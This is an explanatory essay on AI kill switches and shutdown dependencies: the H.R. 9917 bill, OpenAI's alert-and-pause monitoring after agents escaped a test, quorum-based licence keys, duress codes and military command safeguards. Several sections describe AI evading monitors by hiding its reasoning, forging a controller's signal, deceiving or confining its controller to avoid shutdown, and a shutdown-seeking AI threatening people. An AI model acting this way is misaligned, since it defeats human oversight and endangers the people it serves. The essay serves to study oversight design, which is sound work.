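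The order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill doesn't require the secretary to weigh the incident against the harm to people who would lose the service. When writing the general rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to have companies move essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The bill doesn't guarantee that a backup would exist when an order came.

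A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it took in $100 million a day, the fine would be at most a fifth of its revenue, and it might keep the model running while it fought in court. The attorney general could ask a judge to intervene, but the government would have no switch of its own. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the plan would still rely on private companies to cooperate.

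Under H.R. 9917, covered models would keep running if a disaster killed the secretary and everyone else with authority to act, so the bill would not create a shutdown dependency. The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, whereas the July breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment, but would find it harder to argue that an unreleased model is covered, because the bill applies to companies that offer the technology to others.

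At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists supporters from both parties but no votes on it. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. That may be difficult, because in September the Senate blocked another bill, by Republican John Kennedy, that would have required AI developers to install an emergency shutdown.

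Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, thinks this debate is premature. Giella quotes him as saying that there aren't yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and reports that he would prefer compulsory monitoring. The July incident partly supports him. Agents did get into other people's computers, but the problem was that nobody stopped them in time, which better monitoring might have changed. A dependency is meant for a more extreme case, where nobody is left to monitor the AI, or the people monitoring it can no longer act.

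The European Union already has a power like the one in the American bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The power applies only to the EU market, and the public doesn't know whether the Commission has used it.

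### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI is building something closer to a dead man's switch. Its technical report on the July incident describes software that examines a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. Severe alerts page them at any hour. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

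An hour could therefore pass before anyone began to stop the model. Goryachev notes that the second half-hour is the time allowed for checking an alert, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure for the whole time from alert to stop. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, an hour's delay would have been acceptable. But OpenAI made this judgement about its monitoring afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

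OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests of its models if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This is a shutdown dependency, with a reply to the page as the presence signal. It resembles a train's vigilance system, except that the countdown would start only after the software had raised an alert. If a model could hide its intentions from the software, nobody would be paged and the countdown would never start. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their goals.

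On 2 September, OpenAI answered questions about the incident from members of Congress led by Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that the company's engineers were working on "automated shutdown capabilities". According to Goryachev, the letter described the end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such a procedure would be an automatic kill switch. It would not need a human decision but, unlike a dependency, would still need the software to detect the danger.

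For now, staff who receive an alert can stop an experiment, or let it continue if they decide the alert is false. It is less clear who could overrule them or restart the work. OpenAI's report says it still has to settle who may pause or end an activity and who must approve restarting it. Outsiders also have little information. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for not releasing the incident logs that lawmakers had requested.

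Internal evaluations are a sensible place to try making AI depend on human presence, because an attacker would gain little by threatening to stop them. If a test stops by mistake, researchers lose some time and can run it again. The same mechanism in a service that hospitals and banks used would give an attacker a reason to set off false alerts and keep the staff from answering them.

### Who holds the key

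Petrie mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible signers of the licences, but doesn't say who should sign them. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find the same gap in proposals for kill switches. The choice of keyholder determines who can threaten whom, even if the circuit is the same.

If the company that makes the chips or the model holds the key, it gains leverage over its customers, including any government that depends on its products. It also loses money whenever those products stop. The company might therefore automate the renewals to avoid interruptions, and the chips or model would then keep working after everyone with authority had gone. Requiring renewals would no longer make the AI safer, but the company could still refuse to renew a particular customer's licence.

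A government that held the key would gain leverage over AI companies and over every country that had bought the chips. China's suspicions about Nvidia show how buyers might react to a switch they knew about. The government could also use its power quietly, by failing to renew an expiring licence and blaming a technical fault. A court would then have to order officials to sign a new one, and the victims' losses would grow each day until they did. An order under H.R. 9917, by contrast, would require a formal finding, notice to users where practicable and a report to Congress, and the company could challenge it in court.

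Several states could share control, so that no single government could run the system for its own benefit. But if every state had to approve each renewal, any one of them, however small, could stop everybody's chips or threaten to. If one state's approval were enough, no state could cause a stop alone, but an AI or a usurper could keep the system running by capturing just one of them.

The campaign group ControlAI suggests in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that companies and governments each have their own kill switches, and that world leaders have a way to warn one another and shut down dangerous systems together. It also proposes regular drills, such as turning off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. A drill would show whether the switch worked and which services had no backup. But five minutes would reveal little about the effects of a week-long shutdown, and the results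 would be valuable to anyone planning to threaten a shutdown.

The keyholder might also have leverage over the AI. If a system had learned to avoid being turned off, a person who controlled its renewals could threaten to let them lapse unless it did something its rules prohibited. This risk is speculative, and the threat would be harder to make if several people had to agree to withhold a renewal. Such a threat would also give the system a reason to seek control of the key.

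One of the threats to an off switch that Barnett and Scher list is a hostile AI using it to shut down other AI activities. An AI that obtained the key for signing chip licences could keep its own chips running and refuse to renew the licences for everyone else's, including chips that people were using to defend themselves against it.

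## How can a system tell that its controller is present and free?

A chip that receives a valid licence can confirm that somebody used the secret key, but, as with every presence signal, it can't confirm who that was, whether they understood what they were signing, or whether someone was forcing them to sign.

### Five things a signal may prove

Designers may take a signal to mean that the controller is alive, alert, authorised, informed or acting freely.

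A sleeping train driver is alive but not alert. A dismissed engineer whose password still works may be awake but has no authority to approve anything. An authorised controller may renew an AI system's permission after reading a report that leaves out a serious failure. A controller who knows what the system is doing may renew its permission only because someone has kidnapped her son.

Fairly simple equipment can test whether the controller is alive and alert. The controller's authority depends on decisions made in an organisation, so a system can check it only against a list that someone keeps up to date. Whether the controller is acting freely is the hardest to test, because a captor will make them behave as if nothing were wrong.

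Testing a person's understanding requires asking them questions. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, proposes that an AI should need a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee. The AI would have to make sure that the person understood the reasons, drawbacks and benefits, perhaps by teaching them the background and quizzing them, instead of just letting them press "Okay". The speaker expected a lot of pressure to drop such a rule because it would slow everything down.

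An AI that teaches its controller about a decision could leave out a danger. Even an attentive controller could then answer every test question correctly and still approve something terrible, so some of the facts have to come from another source. Controllers also can't take a test every hour. A frequent signal will usually show little more than that someone is awake, so a system that needs informed approval has to ask for it separately.

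### The pedal at Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train overturned on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The train was travelling at about 117 kilometres per hour on a curve with a limit of 60. The NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation report, *Waterfall*, found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after leaving the station. According to Research Data Australia, a public inquiry concluded that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest.

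The train had a dead man's pedal that should have applied the brakes. But the driver weighed about 118 kilograms, and the weight of his legs probably held the pedal in position. Investigators had police officers of his size pretend to be unconscious in a simulator, then checked the results on a moving train. They found that someone over 110 kilograms with both feet well forward could hold the pedal without trying. The pedals they measured took 84 to 96 newtons to set, but only about half that force to keep set.

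The railway had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor reported that the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal down, and in 1991 the manufacturer agreed that this was theoretically possible for someone over 115 kilograms. The inquiry concluded that the railway had filed the warnings and forgotten them, according to Railway Gazette.

Routine maintenance could not have revealed the fault. In the only recorded test the investigators found, an engineer pressed the pedal with one foot until a light came on. The test showed that the pedal could detect a foot, but not that it could tell a conscious driver from an unconscious one.

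Some drivers apparently defeated the pedal on purpose. Investigators examined a random sample of 29 carriages, and all of them had marks that matched a wedged wooden pole, such as the handle of the red flag in the driver's cab. A pole would have kept the signal going even in an empty cab. Drivers had also complained of strain injuries from the controls, which may help explain why some looked for a substitute. Staff who had to confirm every few minutes that an AI system should keep running might likewise write a short program to do it for them.

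A vigilance device requires a fresh action at intervals, so an unconscious driver can't keep the train running just by the weight of a leg on the pedal. At Waterfall, about 70 seconds passed between the driver's last likely action and the point where the train overturned. The investigators concluded that a device already fitted to some other trains in the state could have slowed the train enough to keep it upright. The following January, the state's premier announced that all trains of this type would get vigilance devices.

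The investigators didn't consider a vigilance device a complete substitute for the pedal, because on other stretches of track a train could reach a dangerous speed before the device applied the brakes. A pedal can respond at once if the driver falls away from it, but if the driver collapses onto the pedal, a vigilance device can detect it. In a separate report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) warned that vigilance devices might be less effective on busy city railways, partly because of the drivers' workload.

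The Waterfall train also had a guard who could have applied the emergency brake. He realised the train was out of control only when it failed to slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. Nobody had trained him to recognise a speeding train, and some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers. A colleague can notice signs in a controller that a pedal can't detect, but has to know what to look for and feel able to act.

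### A lost connection with a healthy pilot

At Waterfall, the signal continued even though no one was effectively in control. Drones often have the opposite problem. A pilot on the ground may be alert and trying to regain control while no commands reach the aircraft.

The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), which adopts international standards and took effect in November 2026, distinguishes a brief interruption from a lost link. When the connection becomes too weak, slow or unreliable for the pilot to manage the flight, it has a set "decision time" to recover before the aircraft enters the lost-link state. The length of the decision time depends on the safety needs of the airspace.

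The FAA's *Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, a set of instructions for American air traffic controllers, describes what happens when a drone loses the link to its pilot. The drone may broadcast the code 7400, which signals the lost link, and it follows a procedure programmed before the flight. Controllers look up this procedure and make room for the drone to carry it out. The instructions also cover what to do if the pilot reports that the drone is not following the procedure, so they allow for a pilot who has lost the link but can still reach controllers.

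The lost-link procedure is the same whatever caused the connection to fail, so it has to be reasonably safe whether the pilot has died or the drone has flown behind a mountain. Stopping the engine at once would be a poor choice in either case. An older FAA notice, *UAS Lost Link*, requires the flight to end if nobody can establish a link, but only as a further step. An AI system that loses contact could likewise finish or undo its current step and alert the people nearby, without assuming that its controllers are dead.

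Under the Sierra Leone rules, a lost-link state continues after the radio signal returns, until the pilot takes a deliberate action to restore normal control. A similar rule for AI would give people a chance to check what the system had done while out of contact before letting it resume its work.

### How many missed signals should cause a stop?

Suppose an office sends an AI system a signal every hour, and each signal has a 1% chance of going missing for an innocent reason, independently of the others. About 88 of the 8,760 signals sent in a year will go missing. If a single miss caused a stop, the system would stop needlessly about every four days.

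If the system stops only after two misses in a row, a false stop requires one signal to arrive and the next two to go missing. The chance of this sequence starting at any given signal is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. That averages 0.87 false stops a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.87</sup>, or about 58%. Requiring a third miss makes false stops about a hundred times rarer.

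| Misses in a row before a stop | Chance of a false stop in a year | How long the system runs after losing its controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | Up to 1 hour |
| 2 | 58% | 1 to 2 hours |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2 to 3 hours |
| 4 | 0.009% | 3 to 4 hours |

Whether the extra hour is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the controllers really disappear. Waiting for three misses instead of two prevents about 0.86 false stops a year but adds a 1% chance of an extra hour without a controller. That is worthwhile unless the hour would do more than 86 times as much harm as a false stop. Waiting for a fourth miss prevents fewer than 0.01 more false stops a year, so it makes sense only if an uncontrolled hour would do less harm than a false stop.

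More frequent signals shorten the delay, but they may not reduce the risk of a false stop, because a single cause can block several signals in a row. With a signal every ten minutes and a stop after four misses, the system would run for only 30 to 40 minutes after losing its controller. The yearly chance of a false stop would be about 0.05% if each miss were independent of the others. But a cable that fails for 40 minutes will usually block four signals, and if only one person can send the signals, that person will miss many in a row every night while asleep.

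Suppose there is a one in five chance each year of a storm that cuts the connection for six hours. If the system stops after three missed signals, this raises the yearly chance of a false stop from 0.9% to about 21%. Requiring a fourth miss reduces it only to 20%, because a storm that blocks three signals will block the fourth too. To get through the storm, the system would have to tolerate six misses, and it could then run for up to seven hours after actually losing its controller.

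Jamming is harder to plan for, because the attacker chooses how long it lasts. If the system stops after seven missed signals, an attacker can stop it by blocking seven. A higher limit makes this more difficult, but it also gives an AI that has lost its controller more time to act. A second connection, such as a telephone line beside a satellite link, adds little protection if both run on the same power supply.

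### Approval under threat

An attacker who wants the AI to keep running needs either a controller who will cooperate or a convincing forgery of the controller's presence. Jamming the controller's signal or killing the controller would not help.

Authentication can make forgery harder. The Sierra Leone rules require that a drone always be able to confirm that an authorised ground station is controlling it. But an intruder may be sitting at that station. An order can also look genuine when nobody has given it, as when a technical fault sent a mistaken command to Soviet missile units in the 1970s. Calling the controller back may expose a fault or a stolen password, but it is less reliable against an attacker who can imitate the controller's voice.

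If an attacker has captured the real controller, the password, voice and face will all be genuine. The controller could use a duress code to signal secretly that they are acting under threat. Aviation has a publicly known code, 7500, and American air traffic controllers who see it follow their procedures for a hijacked aircraft, but a hijacker who knows the code can watch for it. An AI system's controller could instead have two passwords that both appear to renew the system's permission to operate, one of which also sends a silent alarm to people outside the system.

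Designers must then decide how the AI system should respond to the second password, or duress code. If the system stops at once, the captor may guess why and punish the controller, which gives the controller a reason not to use the code. If it continues as normal, the captor gets what he wanted. The system could keep doing routine work and delay anything irreversible while rescuers respond. But a captor who knows about duress codes may demand both passwords, or threaten to hurt the controller if anything unusual happens.

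A dishonest controller could also use the code to stop the system and claim to have been threatened. The code may not help with subtler pressure. A controller who fears losing her job if she refuses may not see herself as a hostage, and she may worry that she will lose it anyway if she reports the pressure. Designers can ask her to confirm that she is acting freely, but the person threatening her can make her say yes.

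### Why an AI might guard its controller

An AI that needs a person's signal to pursue its goal may, like a captor, develop an incentive to keep that person alive and saying yes.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, starts from fellow computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off before finishing it. Experiments have already produced some evidence of AI systems resisting shutdown.

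A machine with an ordinary off switch may benefit if the person who could use it disappears. With a shutdown dependency, the AI stops when its controller's signals stop, so an AI that acts to keep itself running has a reason to call an ambulance if the controller collapses. This is an advantage, but the AI also has a reason to do anything else that keeps the signals coming.

The AI might hide a serious mistake because its controller would withdraw permission if she knew. It might discourage her from resigning, or from travelling somewhere with a poor connection. An AI that controlled the doors and telephones might confine her. If an AI learned to forge her signal, it would no longer depend on her, and the protection that came from that dependence would disappear.

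How an AI could keep itself running depends on what the signal tests. If it tests only for a pulse, the AI could hold its controller prisoner and keep her healthy. If it requires her to be alert, the AI could still deceive her. If it required her to be free and informed, the AI would have to convince her honestly that its work should continue. No signal tests freedom and understanding perfectly, so an AI could gain by exploiting whatever the test fails to detect.

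The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to press their shutdown button or stop it from being pressed, even when this means giving up something they value. The paper also shows that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

For example, suppose an AI values each day's work at 90% of the previous day's. All its work from today on is then worth ten times today's work. If it would otherwise lose the signal today and never get it back, it would give up almost ten times the value of today's work to keep the signal coming. At 99%, it would give up almost a hundred times that value. Training an AI to plan for the long term could therefore give it a stronger reason to interfere with its controller.

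### An AI that wants to be stopped

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes the opposite approach, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers would make the off button hard to reach and offer the AI access in return for useful work.

In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe that the AI can open only by cracking cryptographic codes. An AI that can't hack must do what people ask to earn access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off instead of using this ability against people. Its designers also learn from the shutdown that it has developed a dangerous ability.

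Goldstein and Robinson see another advantage in giving an AI the goal of shutting down. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might never be completely certain that it had succeeded, and might keep using resources to check or make more. An AI told to shut down can't do anything further once it succeeds. It also has less reason to doubt whether it has succeeded, because if it is still thinking, it knows that it hasn't.

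The main objection is that people switch off machines that misbehave, so an AI whose goal is to be switched off has a reason to misbehave. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI might use a dangerous ability to "scare us into shutting it down". Critics add that causing more harm might work better, because people would respond faster.

In Schelling's terms, this would be compellence, and the demand would come with an unusually good assurance, because an AI that has been switched off can't carry out its threat unless it has arranged for someone or something else to do so. People would often be glad to comply, since they would want to switch off a threatening AI anyway. The danger is greatest where people depend on the AI. A hospital might hesitate to switch off the system that runs its equipment, and the AI might respond by threatening something worse.

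Goldstein and Robinson reply that the objection shows that it's hard to design the AI's surroundings, but not that it's impossible. If an AI meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its designers can switch it off, learn from the failure, and build a version for which misbehaviour is less rewarding than useful work.

One way to do this is a "slow shutdown", in which people would reduce a misbehaving AI's computing power until it was almost off and could no longer manipulate anyone or speed up its own shutdown. If the AI expected this, it might do better to finish the work and earn a quick shutdown.

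They also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems mainly to test methods of developing AI, and then releasing systems with other goals. The released systems would have no reason to frighten customers into switching them off, but they also wouldn't shut themselves down if they developed a dangerous ability.

The reply is strongest when the first failure does little harm. Designers can learn from disturbing pictures, but the first threat from an AI that controls a weapon could be catastrophic. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI with access to a bomb could kill many people while destroying itself, and they accept that it may be impossible to design safe surroundings for a superintelligent system. A slow shutdown would also do little to help a hospital that needed the AI at full speed.

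Conitzer tries to give a capable AI an easier way to shut down than threatening people into switching it off. He imagines two barriers around the AI, with an off button between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak. If designers fear that the AI could manipulate people, they can make the inner barrier open when the AI solves puzzles about human thinking. These puzzles are easier than manipulating anyone, so an AI capable of manipulation should find it easier to solve them and press the button.

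This works only if the designers anticipate every dangerous ability and the AI pursues its goal as they intended. They might also respond to each unwanted shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier, until the barrier no longer gave any warning. Conitzer describes another danger: a powerful AI fails to reach the button for years, people come to depend on it completely, and then it finds a way to switch itself off. This could do as much harm as carrying out a deliberate threat, even though nobody had made one.

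An AI that wanted to be shut down would be especially dangerous if it stopped whenever its controller disappeared, because it could get what it wanted by killing or isolating the controller. It would also have a reason not to call an ambulance if the controller needed one, whereas an AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to call.

Nate Soares and his colleagues had earlier explored ways to make an AI indifferent to its shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson explain that designers would give the AI both ordinary goals and a goal of shutting down, balanced so that, until someone pressed the button, the AI would not care whether anyone did. They think this balance would be much harder to train than a simple desire for shutdown. Even a small error could give the AI a reason to prevent or cause a press. An AI that was perfectly indifferent to losing its controller's signal would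 also have no reason of its own to call for help if the controller collapsed, so its designers would have to make calling for help part of its job.

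## Which design choices take away the power to threaten?

A shutdown can coerce people only if it would hurt them, they know about it and believe it could happen, and giving in is their best way to avoid it. A designer can prevent this coercion by removing any one of these conditions. Removing several is sensible, because a backup system that seems adequate when planned can fail when people need it.

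Keeping a mechanism secret doesn't take away the power to threaten, because the controller can reveal it whenever he wants. Secrecy doesn't prevent harm either. Davis Lu's code was secret, and it still damaged his employer's systems.

### Making the stop harmless

The most direct remedy is to stop only the functions that would be dangerous without a controller. Suppose the port's AI system schedules cranes, pays contractors, rewrites its own code and connects to other companies' computers. If its controllers disappeared, it could keep scheduling cranes but lose the other three powers. Anyone who threatened to make the controllers disappear could then do little more to the port than delay its payments to contractors.

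Engineers can shut down one function without stopping others only if they have kept the functions apart. After an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in July, the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) called for layered "firebreaks" to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role. The proposal concerned nuclear command, but a port would need similar barriers. If the cranes and the payments ran through the same account, closing the account would stop both.

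Stopping only part of a system can be dangerous too. Richmond's waterworks flooded because the pumps stopped while the water kept flowing, so engineers have to test the combination of parts they plan to leave running. An AI system could also use cranes that were left running to do some deliberate damage. A partial stop works best where the essential work is also the least dangerous, which may not be true of a system that runs a power grid.

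If the essential work has to stop, people need an alternative to obeying the controller. One is a substitute that doesn't rely on the same controller, supplier or network. Another is to let other people restart the system. In the town whose water pumps ran only while the superintendent pressed a button, the council could give her deputy and a county engineer their own buttons. The buttons would have to work even if she objected, so she couldn't hold the only password, and both people would need practice using them.

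The council could also tie authority to the superintendent's post instead of to her personally. The pumps would accept a signal from whoever the council listed as superintendent, and if she died or resigned, the council would enter the next name. The townspeople would no longer need to keep her alive and content. But anyone who could edit the list could take control of the pumps, so changing it should require more than one person.

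The last remedy is never to design a system so that losing a person triggers a harmful action. If the system only stops, other people may be able to replace the service it provided, but they can't undo a missile strike on a city. Leaving out the harmful action adds nothing to the cost of building the system, and it disadvantages only those who wanted the threat. The system can still do harmless things when its controller disappears, such as calling an ambulance or alerting a successor.

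### From $300 million to $4 million

The port's hostage value was $300 million because substitutes could do only a quarter of the work and a new system would take ten days to install. Suppose the port buys an older scheduling program from another company, which lets its staff do 90% of the work, and keeps a tested installation ready so it can restore full service in one day. The uncovered share falls to 10%, and the hostage value becomes 0.10 × $40 million × 1, or $4 million. If the supplier demanded $50 million, that would be more than twelve times the cost of refusing.

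Either measure alone would achieve most of this reduction. The substitute would cut the loss to $40 million, and the fast restart would cut it to $30 million. If the chance of a stop from any cause is 2% a year, whichever measure the port buys first saves it more than $5 million a year on average, and the other adds less than $1 million. A port that looked only at average losses might therefore buy just one. The reason to buy both is that either may fail. If the one-day restart took ten days, for example, the substitute would still hold the loss to $40 million.

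Keeping a substitute ready costs money every year. The port must update the old program as its berths and cranes change, and give staff time to practise with it. A small hospital might find that too expensive. Several hospitals could share one, but if they all lost the same AI system at once, they could overwhelm the substitute, as San Francisco's robotaxis overwhelmed the people meant to help them.

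A fast restart also carries a safety risk. It is useful if the controllers have died in a plane crash, but dangerous if the AI has killed or deceived them. In that case the AI should stay off, but it would only have to persuade the people who can restart it, and they would be under pressure to get the port working within a day.

The port can avoid much of this danger by having the old program do most of the work while investigators keep the AI off. The substitute must not be a copy of the same model, because a copy might have the same fault. If the substitute covers 90% of the work, each day of investigation costs $4 million, or $120 million a month. If it covered 99%, a month would cost $12 million. A good substitute is worth more than a fast restart when the AI may have to stay off for a long time, although the two are worth about the same under the formula for a short stop.

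### Three keys out of five

A quorum can keep one person from holding the power to renew or restart. Suppose five people hold keys, the system needs three of them to renew its permission, and each is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others. A renewal fails if at least three are unavailable at once. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the chance that exactly three are unavailable is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances that four or five are unavailable brings the total to about 0.12%.

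With daily renewals, that means one failure every two or three years. With a single keyholder, it would be one every 20 days. If each permission lasted a day or two longer than the gap between renewals, most of these failures would not stop anything.

The AI can't keep running on two signatures, so an attacker can force a stop by keeping three of the five keyholders from signing, whether by killing them, capturing them or persuading them to refuse. To prevent a stop that the keyholders want, the attacker needs three valid signatures. Killing keyholders doesn't produce signatures, so the attacker has to persuade three of them, force them to sign or steal their keys.

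| Signatures needed | Chance that a renewal fails | People to remove or win over to force a stop | People to win over, coerce or rob to prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | 5 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 1 | 5 |

With five keyholders, the last two columns add up to six. Changing the number of signatures required therefore makes one kind of attack harder and the other easier, so a designer who fears both equally will choose three. Making both harder requires more keyholders. If five of nine had to sign, an attacker would need five people for either attack, and renewals would fail only about 0.003% of the time. But nine people are harder to vet and protect than five, and the attacker can target the weakest.

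An attacker who can't reach three keyholders may still gain by killing one or two. With one of the five dead, renewals fail 1.4% of the time. With two dead, all three survivors have to sign, and renewals fail 14% of the time. The owner therefore has to replace lost keyholders quickly.

The 0.12% also depends on the five keyholders being unavailable for separate reasons. If a network fault cuts off all of them on one day in 200, it adds 0.5 percentage points, more than four times the original figure. Shared sources of information also make deception easier. If an AI had a 10% chance of fooling each keyholder separately, it would have less than a 1% chance of fooling at least three. If all five relied on one report that the AI had written, its chance could be close to 10%. Keyholders in different places, with different employers and sources of information, protect better than a larger group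 in one office.

### Orders that no soldier can refuse

A quorum is also one way to address the danger that whoever commands a machine army could use it for any purpose. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, starts with how human armies limit the damage of a bad order. An order passes through many people, and any of them can question it, carry it out slowly or, if it is plainly unlawful, refuse, so a corrupt general controls less of an army than his rank suggests.

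Drones that obey perfectly remove this protection. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement that air forces are developing, the crew of one aircraft directs several autonomous ones, which replace human pilots who could have hesitated. Torges expects the next step to be a lead drone that can take an order to suppress an area's air defences and divide it into individual attacks by a swarm. If armed forces kept automating higher levels of command, one person could end up commanding everything below them. The danger begins well before that, because a handful of people or machines is much easier to compromise than a thousand.

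Torges names three kinds of attacker who could exploit this: a foreign hacker, an insider staging a coup, and the AI itself, if it pursued its own goals. He borrows three types of safeguard from nuclear command, which has long had to deal with overwhelming force controlled by a few people.

Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptography can prove where an order came from, and engineers can harden the systems that carry it. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, describes what can happen without such proof. In 2025 a state-linked attacker got an AI model to do most of the work in a hacking campaign aimed at about thirty organisations by falsely presenting the work as part of an authorised defensive exercise.

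Containment limits how much of the force any one person or machine can reach, and avoids flaws that every part of the force shares. Suppose a force has four groups with separate keys and software, and a hacker has an independent 5% chance of capturing each one. The chance of capturing all four is one in 160,000, compared with 5% if the whole force used one set of keys. But separate groups give the hacker more targets, so the chance of losing at least one group rises to 19%.

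Soundness of command requires a check on the order itself, even when the order is genuine. Either several people must agree before the force can act, or people lower in the chain of command can refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

Commanders have good reason to want the first two safeguards, which protect their control from other people. They often resist soundness of command because it limits what they can do, and it usually can't be introduced without their agreement. A machine that refuses unlawful orders also raises the question of who decided what counts as unlawful. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over two openly stated contract terms, so it might well see a refusal built into its drones as a supplier's veto. The military would more easily accept narrow, published rules that it had written and tested itself.

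Sharing authority has some benefits for a commander. If his order alone can't move the force, a kidnapper has less to gain by seizing him, and a thief who steals his password can't command the force with it alone. A leader near the end of his term may also welcome limits on his successor. None of this will persuade a leader planning a coup, so a legislature should require the safeguard before the drone force exists, when no leader has to give up control of it.

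### A coup and a dead commander

A country might have thousands of armed drones that act only while the president keeps sending a presence signal. If the president uses them to seize power, the signal never stops and no loss response begins. Integrity of command doesn't help, because the orders are genuine, and containment helps only if the president can't reach every group. The protection therefore has to come from soundness of command. For example, the drones' general permission to operate might expire each month unless three of five officials, including the speaker of parliament and a senior judge, renewed it. The president could still do terrible things within the month, so large operations inside the country would also need these officials' agreement at the time.

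Now suppose a general arrests the president instead, and the signal ends. If the drones stop, neither the general nor the government's defenders can use them, so the advantage passes to whoever has more human soldiers. In a military coup, that may well be the general. If the drones carry on, they keep following the president's last orders. That could protect the parliament building for a few days, unless the general timed the coup for a week when those orders suited him.

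Handing control to a successor could defeat the coup, but if the general is next in line, arresting the president gives him the entire force. Nobody who can create the vacancy should be able to fill it without the consent of others, so the same five officials might have to confirm the successor. In the meantime, the drones could defend a fixed list of places and reject new targets. The officials would also need protection, since a general who can arrest a president can probably arrest three of them and might force them to sign. A duress code could alert people outside but couldn't free the officials.

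In a war, the same responses to losing the commander have different effects. If a foreign missile kills the commander and the drones stop, the enemy has disarmed the force by killing one person, which gives enemies a reason to attack leaders. If the drones carry on, that reason disappears, but they may keep attacking after a ceasefire or follow a plan that no longer makes sense.

Handing over command is the best of these if it is quick and the drones can recognise the new commander. An enemy would try to forge the announcement of a new commander, so integrity of command matters most in the minutes after the old one dies. During that time, the drones could defend themselves and the people they were protecting, without starting new attacks. If nobody with valid authority had taken over within some hours, they could withdraw. With containment, the enemy's missile would leave only one of the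 four groups without a commander.

A defensive pause protects against both a coup and a decapitation strike only if the enemy can't exploit it. An air force may lose little by holding off its attacks for ten minutes, but a missile force under attack could lose most of its weapons in half an hour. The more a force depends on striking quickly, the harder it is to find a response to the loss of human presence that rewards neither a foreign attacker nor a plotter at home.

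### What pledges of human control cover

Governments have made one relevant promise, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by seven states. The United States says it will keep a human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Britain promises "human political control" at all times. Russia, long the exception among the five main nuclear powers, said in its report to a 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays "a decisive role". China, France, India and Pakistan have backed the principle in different words. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

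These are statements of policy, and governments can change them. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* explains that disavowal is easy because voters would punish a democratic leader who proposed such an algorithm, and autocrats are even less willing to let anyone or anything else make their decisions.

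That argument doesn't account for why a leader might automate retaliation. Under Kim's law, he still makes the decision, but in advance. In the Estonian scenario, Putin also gave the order, and the computer only carried it out. Either government could say that a human had decided. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop only if an operator must select and authorise the specific targets. An automatic launch wouldn't meet that definition, but nuclear states haven't agreed on one. A pledge would rule out a commitment device only if it required a human decision at the time of use, after the event meant to justify it.

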